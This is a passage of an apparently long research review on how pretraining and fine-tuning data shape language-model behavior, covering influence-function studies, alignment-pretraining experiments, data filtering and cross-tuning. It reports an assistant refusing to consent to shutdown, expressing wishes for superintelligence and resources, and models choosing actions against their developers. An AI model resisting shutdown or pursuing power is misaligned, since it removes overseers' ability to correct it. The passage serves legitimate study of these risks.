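To compare long answers with short ones, Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by the answer's information content in nats, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer. For both models, the total positive influence per nat was lower for most mathematical questions than for most factual ones, and it varied less from question to question. The difference was larger for the 35B model. The researchers conclude that when the models reason, they depend less on any single document and draw on a more general set of documents.

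The study has no scores for SFT examples, so it cannot rule out another explanation. SFT may have supplied much of the step-by-step method, which would reduce the influence of pretraining passages on mathematical answers even if the models learned mathematics and facts from pretraining in the same way.

Influence can be concentrated in a few passages even when its total is low. For the 35B model, the highest-ranked passages held a larger share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many passages, but they warn that the result could be noise. For the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence, the top passage was unrelated to the question.

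In Anthropic's 22-billion-parameter model, influence was also partly concentrated and partly spread out. The top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, but individual scores were small. A score of 1 means that adding one copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7, and no passage scored that high for any of the eight queries Anthropic plotted. Except for famous quotations, the researchers found no clear case of the assistant copying a reply from a training passage.

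### The role of code

Code was heavily overrepresented among influential passages for mathematics. StackExchange is a group of question-and-answer sites that includes many programming questions. Its passages were 50 times as common in the top 50 as in the training data with the 7B model, and 62 times as common with the 35B model. Other code was about twice as common as in the training data, even much further down the rankings. For factual questions, Wikipedia was five to six times as common among influential passages as in the training data, and a collection of mathematics and trivia was 16 to 27 times as common.

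These figures support the claim that code has large effects in both directions on answers of this kind, but they do not establish that more code would improve reasoning. Ruis and colleagues found nearly the same sources at the bottom of the rankings, among the passages that made the answers less likely. Code and StackExchange were also overrepresented for the control questions, which require no reasoning. Determining whether adding code to pretraining helps overall would require a training run with a different data mixture.

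### The reply that objects to being shut down

In Anthropic's best-known example, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and writes that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue for as long as possible.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage comes from a science-fiction story about Hal, a spaceship's computer. The crew is about to leave Hal behind, and one of them suspects it is lonely. Anthropic describes Hal as pleading with the crew to stay, but in the excerpt the paper prints, Hal only regrets their departure and asks for their reasons while continuing the countdown. The second most influential passage is about a man near death in a desert, facing a snake. In a separate search among passages selected by keyword, the top result was a monologue in which the parts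 of a chronically ill person's body argue with one another. Most of the influential passages were science fiction about machines that behave like living things, often with some wish to survive.

Two other replies gave similar results. In one, the assistant was asked about its goals and said it wanted to become superintelligent and acquire resources. In the other, it planned a paperclip factory that would defend itself against attempts to stop production. For both replies, almost all the top passages were articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. Many of those for the factory reply discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal without limit.

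Anthropic concludes that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions in its training text at an abstract level, rather than copying sentences or planning to survive. The search found no matching sentences, which is good evidence against copying because the same search easily found the sources of famous quotations. The evidence against planning is less direct, because a model that learned to plan could still have learned about shutdown from these stories, and a ranking of passages does not show how the network uses what it learned.

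The scores are too small for any single story to explain such a reply. One of the top passages for the paperclip reply had a score of 0.075, so another copy of it would make the reply about 8% more likely. Measuring the combined effect of all such stories requires training models on different amounts of text about AI, which later researchers have done.

Passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant, so Anthropic's researchers marked them as spurious and generally left them out of the examples. This makes the lists somewhat more coherent than the raw rankings. The researchers could not tell whether these passages reflected an error in the method or a real effect.

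### Model size and language

The science-fiction passages appeared only for large models. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages for the shutdown reply included one about Anglican bishops in colonial America and one about a coalition crisis in Israel. These passages share words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing".

Anthropic saw the same change for other queries, including a word problem about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends. Excluding five passages that only repeated words such as "add", the small model's top passage came from a lawsuit over clips used to secure an elevator car. The 52-billion-parameter model's second passage calculates the average number of friends in a group. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, even the small model's top passages often contained the answer.

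In the language experiment, the researchers took the ten English passages that most influenced the shutdown reply at each model size. They translated the prompt and the reply into Korean and Turkish and computed the passages' influence on the translations. Their influence was negligible for the smallest model and grew with model size. A query about water gave the same pattern. Overlapping words can't explain this result, so it is the study's best evidence that large models generalize from the meaning of a text. It also means a search limited to the prompt's language would miss relevant documents. Ruis and colleagues likewise found answers to English factual questions in influential French, Spanish and Portuguese passages.

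For translation, a passage's influence depended on the order of the languages. When a query asked for a translation from English into Mandarin, one influential passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116. With the order reversed, the same passage scored 0.030, only slightly more than the 0.020 for its Mandarin text alone.

The two Command R models had the same pretraining data, but for the 36 questions that both received, the average correlation between their influence scores was only 0.02, and the highest was 0.19. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model relies on very different documents, but noise in the estimates or differences between the models' written answers could also explain it. Repeating the analysis on two models of equal size with different random seeds would help to distinguish these possibilities. Rankings in the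 MAGIC experiments in the previous section did not transfer between seeds, which is a reason for caution. Whatever the explanation, a list of influential documents for one model is a poor guide to which documents influence another.

### What a search of one stage leaves out

An influence search can rank only the data it covers. In the one-parameter example, a perfect search limited to pretraining documents would rank the document at 3 first, with an influence of +0.36. The fine-tuning example at 11 has about ten times that influence, +3.58, but it would not be on the list, and nothing in the list would show that it was missing.

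The analysis of the shutdown reply has the same gap. Fine-tuning taught the assistant to answer in the first person as an AI, and particular conversations in the fine-tuning data may have taught it to express preferences about itself. Those conversations could have had more influence than any story about Hal, or much less. Anthropic lists studying only pretrained models as a limitation and calls the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning an important subject for later work.

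Ruis and colleagues justify leaving out the SFT data by citing earlier studies in which SFT mainly enhanced abilities the model already had. This is a reasonable way to choose where to look first, but it assumes part of the answer to whether pretraining or fine-tuning is responsible for a behavior, so their results can't serve as independent evidence for that answer. They suggest applying the method to the fine-tuning data in future work.

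Their retraining tests covered only fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned an earlier 7B Cohere model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions from the DROP dataset, removed 2,000 of them by different methods, and fine-tuned it again. Accuracy was 57% after random removal, 43% after removing the examples with the highest gradient similarity, and 38% after removing those with the highest EK-FAC influence. On multiple-choice questions from the RACE dataset, removing 2,500 of 10,000 examples by the same methods gave accuracies of 81%, 79% and 74%. So the scores can identify fine-tuning examples that matter for accuracy. The researchers did not remove pretraining passages and retrain, because of the computation it would take. Anthropic checked its estimates against the modified objective described earlier, not against retraining.

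Both studies are best read as early demonstrations that the calculation is possible at this scale. A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that repeats either study on a fully open model, and none that removes the top-ranked pretraining documents and retrains the model. Outsiders cannot repeat the original studies because the pretraining data is private. Olmo 3 would be a natural candidate for such work because its data and checkpoints are public.

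Some newer experiments test a related idea by training on artificial data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that different kinds of abstract, rule-generated data improve different algorithmic skills, and that such data improved multiplication more than ordinary web text did. Some combinations brought no benefit. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that a first phase of training on abstract data also raised scores on two tests of commonsense reasoning. Because these experiments change the training data, they give stronger evidence of cause than an influence score does. But the data is very different from the worksheets and code that ranked highly for Command R, so the results make the claim by Ruis and colleagues more plausible but do not test it.

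### Where an assistant's description of itself enters

No comparable influence study covers how assistants describe themselves, but with open models, researchers can use a simpler method: counting the relevant phrases in each dataset and testing the checkpoints in between. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) did this for Pythia, a model family whose training text predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, and for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

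The phrase "as an AI language model" does not occur in Pythia's corpus. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, which stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining data, and 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the SFT data, a difference of about four orders of magnitude. Because Dolma is so much larger, the total counts are much closer, at roughly 700 in Dolma and 1,700 in the SFT data. The base model therefore had some opportunity to learn the phrase, but only from a tiny share of its training text.

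Šekrst sampled continuations of questions about inner life, framed in five ways, from checkpoints of OLMo 2. The base model mentioned an AI in the third person in 29% of continuations. It rarely wrote as an AI in the first person, and 74% of the continuations in which it did continued a story about a chatbot. The last base checkpoint produced about 6 first-person continuations for every 100 third-person ones, while the finished assistant produced 195. Pretraining had evidently taught the model to write about machines that talk about themselves, and fine-tuning made it write as such a machine in the first person.

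This fits the shutdown example, where a model's first-person reply drew on stories about machines. But Šekrst removed no data, and comparing checkpoints attributes any behavior that depends on both stages to the later one. A base model that had never read about chatbots might have learned the same self-description from SFT, or learned it less well.

The fine-tuned self-description was also unstable. The finished assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 samples when asked directly, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. The checkpoint after SFT made that claim in only 3 of 25 samples on the same prompt, so preference tuning or the reinforcement learning that followed made it more common, at least for this prompt. When Šekrst left out the formatting that marks a conversation, the fine-tuned models largely behaved like base models again.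 All the models were small, and larger assistants with more elaborate fine-tuning may be more consistent.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that different models describe themselves in similar ways because they learn a shared picture of AI assistants from pretraining text, and because no stage of ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. In its experiments, a model predicted its own behavior better when given a record of its past behavior, but another model given the same record predicted that behavior at least as well. This is evidence against the model having special knowledge of itself. The study did not trace the self-descriptions to any documents, so their pretraining origin remains an interpretation.

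*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests more directly how a self-description affects other behavior. The researchers wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five self-conceptions, in which a model answers questions about what it is. They used Claude Opus 5 to check that no dialogue expressed a preference, intention, value judgment or claim about consciousness. They argue that any later change in behavior therefore cannot originate from the training data.

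This holds for the content of the behavior, which must come from something the model had already learned, but not for its cause. If a model resisted shutdown when trained on these dialogues but not when trained without them, the dialogues would be necessary for the behavior even though none mentions it. Their effect would also depend on what the model had read about entities of that kind. Measuring that dependence requires giving the same dialogues to models that differ only in their pretraining data.

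## What happens when pretraining data changes and fine-tuning stays the same?

Researchers can measure how some pretraining text affects a finished assistant by pretraining two models on data that differs only in that text, giving both the same fine-tuning, and comparing them. The influence studies of Command R and of Anthropic's models did not include this test. The test is rare because every variant needs its own pretraining run. At about 7 billion parameters, each run costs roughly $35,000 even with a corpus a tenth the size of Olmo 3's.

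Researchers usually measure the behavior twice, in the base models and again after fine-tuning. Let $b_1$ and $b_0$ be the rates in the base models with and without the text, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ the rates after fine-tuning. The two differences are

$$d_{\text{before}} = b_1 - b_0 \qquad d_{\text{after}} = a_1 - a_0$$

The difference between the two models after fine-tuning is the necessity effect of the pretraining data, which was $v(PF) - v(F)$ in the four-run example. It includes only the effect that pretraining data has through the parameters, because both models receive the same fine-tuning text. There are five possible outcomes, and in four of them, testing only the base models leads to the wrong conclusion about the fine-tuned assistant.

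| Outcome | Example: difference before and after, in points | Mistake from testing only the base models |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | +20, then +20 | None |
| Shrinks | +20, then +8 | Overestimating the effect |
| Vanishes | +20, then 0 | Expecting an effect that the assistant doesn't show |
| Reverses | +20, then −10 | Expecting the opposite effect |
| Appears only after fine-tuning | 0, then −10 | Missing the effect |

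### Text about AI systems

The science-fiction passages that ranked highly for the shutdown reply suggest that stories about badly behaved machines may make assistants behave badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI, in their usage, is one that deceives its developers, gathers power or resists correction. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, in four variants:

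- Unfiltered: ordinary text, including whatever it happens to contain about AI.
- Filtered: a keyword filter removed text about AI and about hostile non-human minds, 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. Repeated documents from the remaining text filled the gap.
- Misaligned-AI documents added: the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI takes a harmful action, about 1% of the tokens in both stages.
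- Aligned-AI documents added: the unfiltered text plus the same share of documents in which an AI faces such a situation and acts acceptably.

The synthetic documents imitate research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and plot summaries. They also explain why the AI rejected the other option.

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents cover only the situations in the first group, so the textbook questions test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

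All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on about 260,000 pairs of responses. This training followed the recipe for Olmo 3's instruction-following variant, without its reinforcement learning step. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The fine-tuned models had a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

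| Variant | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Fine-tuned, article questions | Fine-tuned, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

During fine-tuning, the benefit of the aligned-AI documents shrank from 35.5 to 24.2 points on the article questions because the unfiltered model improved, while the model trained on those documents hardly changed. Without a system prompt, the aligned-AI model's rate rose to 13.2%, which was still below the unfiltered model's 34.9%.

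Filtering had a smaller effect, which shrank from 13.8 points to 5.8 on the article questions. The effect was 4.1 points without a system prompt and 9.6 with one that said only that the model was an AI assistant. Filtering helped even less when the researchers combined it with aligned-AI documents. In the base models, it lowered the rate from 9.2% to 4.2%. After fine-tuning, the rate with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt was 9.3% for the unfiltered model and 7.3% for the filtered one. Without a system prompt, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

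The misaligned-AI documents produced the strangest result. On the article questions, the model pretrained with them was 6.1 points worse than the unfiltered model before fine-tuning but 12.6 points better afterward. On the textbook questions, the two models were only half a point apart before fine-tuning, but the misaligned-AI model was 16.8 points better afterward.

### The effect of adding the documents late

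Tice and colleagues also trained variants that saw synthetic documents only in midtraining (the last 9% of base-model training) or only in an extra billion tokens of training after it. These variants received about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, less than a tenth of the amount in the main variants. The table gives their rates on the article questions, again with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt for the fine-tuned models.

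| Synthetic documents | When they were added | Base model | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Aligned AI | After midtraining | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned AI | After midtraining | 73.5% | 42.6% |

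Documents added late had the largest effects on the base models, but these effects also faded most during fine-tuning. The aligned-AI model with documents only in midtraining did better than the one with documents throughout before fine-tuning, but worse afterward. The difference was larger without a system prompt, at 24.2% against 13.2%. A developer who chose between these two data mixes by testing the base models would have picked the one that did worse after fine-tuning. Still, adding the documents late preserved most of the benefit, and it requires no new pretraining run.

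The reversal did not occur when the misaligned-AI documents came late in training. Both models trained this way remained about 9 points worse than the unfiltered model after fine-tuning. This matters for planted data, which is text someone adds to a corpus to change the models trained on it. In these experiments, harmful examples spread throughout training did not leave a harmful tendency in the finished model, but a much smaller amount near the end did.

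Fine-tuning may not explain the whole reversal. For the model trained on misaligned-AI documents throughout, the rate had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although those documents' share of the data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no configuration error that would obviously explain this drop. Midtraining introduced multiple-choice exercises, which could have changed how the model handled the test.

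### Objections to the AI-text experiment

Random guessing between two options gives 50%. The unfiltered base model's 45% and the misaligned-AI model's 51% are close to that, so these models may be choosing without regard to content rather than preferring harmful options. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favor an option because of its position. Each rate averages over both orders of the options, so this tendency moves the rate towards 50%. Some of the improvement from adding aligned-AI documents may therefore come from understanding the questions better. However, guessing can't explain the 67% and 74% rates of the models given misaligned-AI documents late in training, so training on text about AI can create a preference.

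The questions distinguish good conduct from bad, though the evidence shows only that the right answers are obvious to a strong model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time under the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, and 99% of the time when asked to predict a misaligned AI's choice. Choosing between two actions in a short written scenario is much easier than acting well through a long task with tools, which these small models could not attempt.

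The synthetic documents also closely matched the test, with about 2,800 documents of each type for each article question. Simple memorization of answers can't explain the textbook results, since those questions had no documents of their own. But the results may still depend on the documents describing similar situations, because both sets of questions cover the same kinds of risk and have the same writer. Tice and colleagues also added 880 million tokens of fiction that resembled the test less to midtraining. These rewritten public-domain novels, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, reduced misaligned choices far less than the targeted documents did. The targeted documents barely changed the base models' scores on a test of broad personality traits such as openness, so their effect may be narrow. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing an assistant's character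 to old science fiction.

A separate problem is that the filtering result does not isolate the effect of negative portrayals of AI, because the filter also removed neutral and favorable text. Its most frequent triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks", and it caught a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. The comparison therefore measures the effect of nearly all text about AI, plus some unrelated text. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the post announcing *Alignment Pretraining* suggested that filtering might improve alignment directly but cause other kinds of misalignment indirectly.

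Tice and colleagues trained each variant only once. Their error bars show variation between prompt wordings and don't measure how much the result would change with another random seed. For the aligned-AI documents, the number of variants partly makes up for this. Six models received them, at three different times and with either filtered or unfiltered text, and each chose the misaligned action 7% to 14% of the time after fine-tuning with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt. A difference this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. The reversal occurred in only one of three models that received misaligned-AI documents, so it needs a repeat run before anyone uses it to support a theory.

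The most serious limitation is that the safety examples used in fine-tuning mostly taught the model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests from users, whereas the test is about an AI that acts against its own developers. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining effects survive fine-tuning aimed at other risks. Fine-tuning on the same risks might have made all four models behave equally well. Results from two public models offer some support for this. Under the same prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time and Olmo 3 7B 13.3%, about as rarely as the models trained on aligned-AI documents. The comparison is loose because their training differed in many other ways, but it shows that a model can reach such rates without those documents.

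### Toxic text that makes detoxification easier

The clearest reversal comes from an experiment with abusive language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data. The researchers trained each mix twice with different seeds and used an automatic rater to score the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean mix with the 10% mix on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts.

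| Method of detoxification | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity, clean | Real Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Adding the 4chan posts made the base model more toxic. After SFT on general instruction data, the 4chan model was only slightly more toxic than the model trained without the posts, and after DPO it was much less toxic. The same change in pretraining data can therefore have different effects depending on the fine-tuning, so no fixed share of a base model's behavior carries over to the assistant.

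Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how the network represents toxicity. A network often represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. When it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions must overlap, and suppressing one concept then disturbs others. The researchers measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other, where $v_i$ is the unit vector for concept $i$:

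$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert$$

In a toy network with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in training overlapped more with the others. Adding data for that feature reduced this entanglement towards the average of the other features, about 0.8. By analogy, a model with little abuse in its training data may represent abuse poorly, so later training would not be able to suppress it cleanly.

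Two further results support this explanation in the language models. First, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in a model pretrained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean model. The difference was statistically significant, and the 4chan model also had more parts whose activity could be used to identify toxic text especially well. Second, weak steering, which shifts the activity of 30 such parts away from the toxicity direction while the model writes, reduced toxicity much more in the model pretrained with 10% 4chan data than in the clean model. It worsened general text prediction by almost the same amount in both.

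With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan data made up 10% of the pretraining data, and it rose again above that. These models were trained on only about 20 billion tokens of clean text, so the best share for a larger model could be very different. Ordinary web corpora also contain more abuse than C4, so a developer who filters lightly may already have enough toxic data.

### Removed knowledge stays absent

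*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed technical text about dangerous biology from pretraining, and the effect persisted under heavy further training. Its models were the same size as those of Tice and colleagues and used the same amounts of pretraining and midtraining data. Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model started from one of the *Deep Ignorance* checkpoints. The strongest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject, as measured by harmless test questions on related facts, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general benchmarks.

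The researchers then trained the models on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted learning it through 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid that suppression but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

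This is a harder test of persistence than ordinary fine-tuning, because training on the later data directly counteracted the difference. But O'Brien and colleagues did not instruction-tune their models, so the experiment doesn't show how much knowledge would appear after that step. The result also applies only to what the models can answer without help from the prompt. When a prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it.

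Filtering out toxic or generally harmful text does not give the same protection. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered this way, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works better against knowledge than against propensities. A technical fact is precise and occurs in few documents, so a model that never saw those documents has to learn it from scratch. A few later examples can bring out a propensity such as rudeness or compliance, because it requires no rare information. A model may even need to have seen harmful text to refuse harmful requests well.

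The distinction fits these experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as speculation. It also doesn't mean that planting knowledge is as easy as removing it. When O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about the removed subject during midtraining, they found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the biological vocabulary helped the models guess. The same technique worked for a propensity in Tice and colleagues' study, where synthetic documents strongly affected the models' choices.

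### Later experiments on persistence

Follow-up work has not settled how well pretraining effects survive more demanding fine-tuning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several experiments that added documents about good AI conduct between pretraining and fine-tuning. In one, documents about a constitution (a written statement of how the model should behave) improved behavior on tasks with tools, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length, and the documents didn't clearly improve behavior in realistic conversations or tasks. In a third, the documents helped in several settings, but less when a model had to resist active pressure. Tice and colleagues used neither reinforcement learning nor reasoning training, so their results can't be used to resolve these differences.

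The form of the added text may matter too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) extends the approach to compassion for animals and compares documents with question-and-answer pairs of similar content. Its researchers expected the documents to generalize better than ordinary SFT. If they do, part of the earlier stage's apparent advantage could come from the format of its data.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the sources and the treatment of harmful text fixed and varied only when the treatment started: at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often gave the most robust models. This advantage was clearest after further fine-tuning on harmless data, so testing only the base models would have underestimated it. Starting at the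 beginning was better for steering the model towards safe responses while it writes, so the best time to introduce data depends on what will happen to the model afterwards.

Researchers also disagree about whether fine-tuning merely hides a difference that could return. In December 2025, a post announcing *Alignment Pretraining* reported that harmless further training moved the models back towards the misalignment rates they had after midtraining. In the February 2026 paper, the models generally kept the rates they had at the end of fine-tuning, even after another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The change between the two versions suggests that whether those rates last depends on the details of further training.

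### Why some differences survive

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning changes the parameters its examples depend on. The calculations of surviving influence showed that it erases an earlier difference faster where the fine-tuning loss curves more steeply. A difference in a parameter therefore persists if no fine-tuning example depends on that parameter, and shrinks or vanishes if many do. Refusing a user's dangerous request and refusing to deceive a developer may depend on partly separate parameters, which would explain why Olmo 3's safety data left most of the gap between Tice and colleagues' models in place.

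Fine-tuning with small steps can't reverse the sign of the difference between two models with one parameter, but it can when they have two. Suppose the behavior is the sum of two parameters, and that 20 steps of fine-tuning preserve 12% of any difference in the first and all of any difference in the second. If some pretraining text raises the first by 3 and lowers the second by 1, the base models trained with and without it differ by +2. After fine-tuning, the difference is $0.12\times3-1=-0.64$. If the text instead raises the first by 1 and still lowers the second by 1, the base models don't differ, but a difference of −0.88 appears after fine-tuning. Uneven forgetting can therefore produce all five outcomes, even when fine-tuning never adds anything that depends on the pretraining data.

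The misaligned-AI documents may have worked this way, teaching both a tendency to choose the harmful action, which fine-tuning weakened, and an ability to recognize it, which remained. This is a conjecture, and it does not by itself explain why the effect did not occur with late documents. Perhaps learning to recognize harmful actions takes more examples than the late variants received.

Uneven forgetting cannot fully explain the toxicity results, because the 4chan model also became less toxic than the clean one when only the prompt changed, and prompting does not change a model's parameters. In that case, the pretraining data must have made the model more responsive to an instruction. Pretraining data can evidently affect how well later methods work, as well as how the model behaves beforehand.

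*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) provides direct evidence about the role of later data. Glass, Tucker and colleagues edited the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusals and another shortened answers. They then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary data. About 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples contained refusals, and comparatively few directly opposed short answers.

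| Measure, averaged over five models | Before the edit | After the edit | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of a brief answer, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

SFT undid most of the change in refusals, although only about one example in a thousand countered that change. It preserved 73% of the change in length on average. Reinforcement learning hardly affected either change. Its data also countered the suppression of refusals, but only through low rewards for harmful answers rather than example refusals to imitate. The SFT and reinforcement learning runs used different data and settings, so the experiment does not show that the choice of algorithm caused the difference.

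After SFT on the same data, three of the five models kept the full change in length, one lost most of it, and one lost all of it. Pressure from the later data therefore doesn't explain everything here either, and the models' previous training must have made a difference.

SFT brought the refusals back but restored on average only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, so the models were now refusing through a different mechanism. The experiment changed weights directly rather than through pretraining data, but it shows that two models can behave alike while an earlier difference between them remains almost intact. When a pretraining effect disappears after fine-tuning, the difference may still exist in the parameters, and other training or a different prompt could make it affect behavior again.

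Fine-tuning data that pushes hard enough on the same behavior can overwhelm a pretraining effect. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four finished models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations for extreme sports. Narrow data like this can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. All four models became misaligned, and none of the pretraining variants gave consistent protection. The aligned-AI documents had lowered the rate of bad choices after fine-tuning that mostly did not address those choices, but they did not make the model resistant to training in the opposite direction. The missing test is to fine-tune the same four base models on data that targets the same risks as the questions. If that closed the gap between the models, the aligned-AI documents would have supplied something that a developer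 could also add during fine-tuning.

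## What happens when fine-tuning datasets are swapped between pretrained models?

Researchers can fine-tune each of two existing base models on the same two datasets, which takes less compute than pretraining new models. If a behavior differs between the base models with both datasets, something about the base models explains the difference, and if it differs between the datasets with both base models, the fine-tuning data does. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky call this cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They applied it to cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment that psychologists first described in people, and concluded that these biases come mainly from pretraining.

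Earlier evidence had suggested that the biases came from fine-tuning. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found stronger biases after fine-tuning in the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families. One measure was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, Mistral's score rose from 0.01 to 0.26 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. But this comparison can't show whether other fine-tuning data would have had the same effect.

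### The two-by-two design

Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and T5-11B, from Google, as base models because the original fine-tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. OLMo's developers had originally fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated dataset made up largely of conversations. T5's developers had used Flan, which consists of more than 1,000 language tasks written as single instructions with answers.

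They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Let $\bar B_{ij}$ be the average bias score over three seeds, where $i$ is the base model (1 for OLMo, 2 for T5) and $j$ is the dataset (1 for Tulu-2, 2 for Flan). The effects of the base model and the dataset are then

$$E_{\text{base}} = \frac{\bar B_{11}+\bar B_{12}}{2}-\frac{\bar B_{21}+\bar B_{22}}{2} \qquad E_{\text{data}} = \frac{\bar B_{11}+\bar B_{21}}{2}-\frac{\bar B_{12}+\bar B_{22}}{2}$$

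The base model's effect is an average over both datasets, and the dataset's effect is an average over both base models, as with Shapley shares. Every run counts in both comparisons, so with twelve runs there are six for each base model and six for each dataset.

### Measuring anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. In one test, the model plays a quality manager at a semiconductor company who must decide how much testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. The control prompt asks only for a percentage. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Both prompts offer the same answer options, from 0% to 100%.

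If $a_1$ is the answer to the control prompt and $a_2$ the answer to the treatment prompt, the score is

$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1-a_2)}{\max(a_1,a_2)}$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the bias expected in people. A model that answers 40% without the anchor and 60% with it scores $20/60 = 0.33$.

Thirty of the 32 biases, including anchoring, come from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues with 1,000 test cases per bias. The other two, belief bias and a preference for guaranteed gains, come from *Instructed to Bias*. Each model's 32 scores form a vector, and the distance between two models' vectors measures how much their biases differ.

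### Which biases followed the base model

The table gives average scores over three seeds for six of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the wording of a choice changes the decision) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
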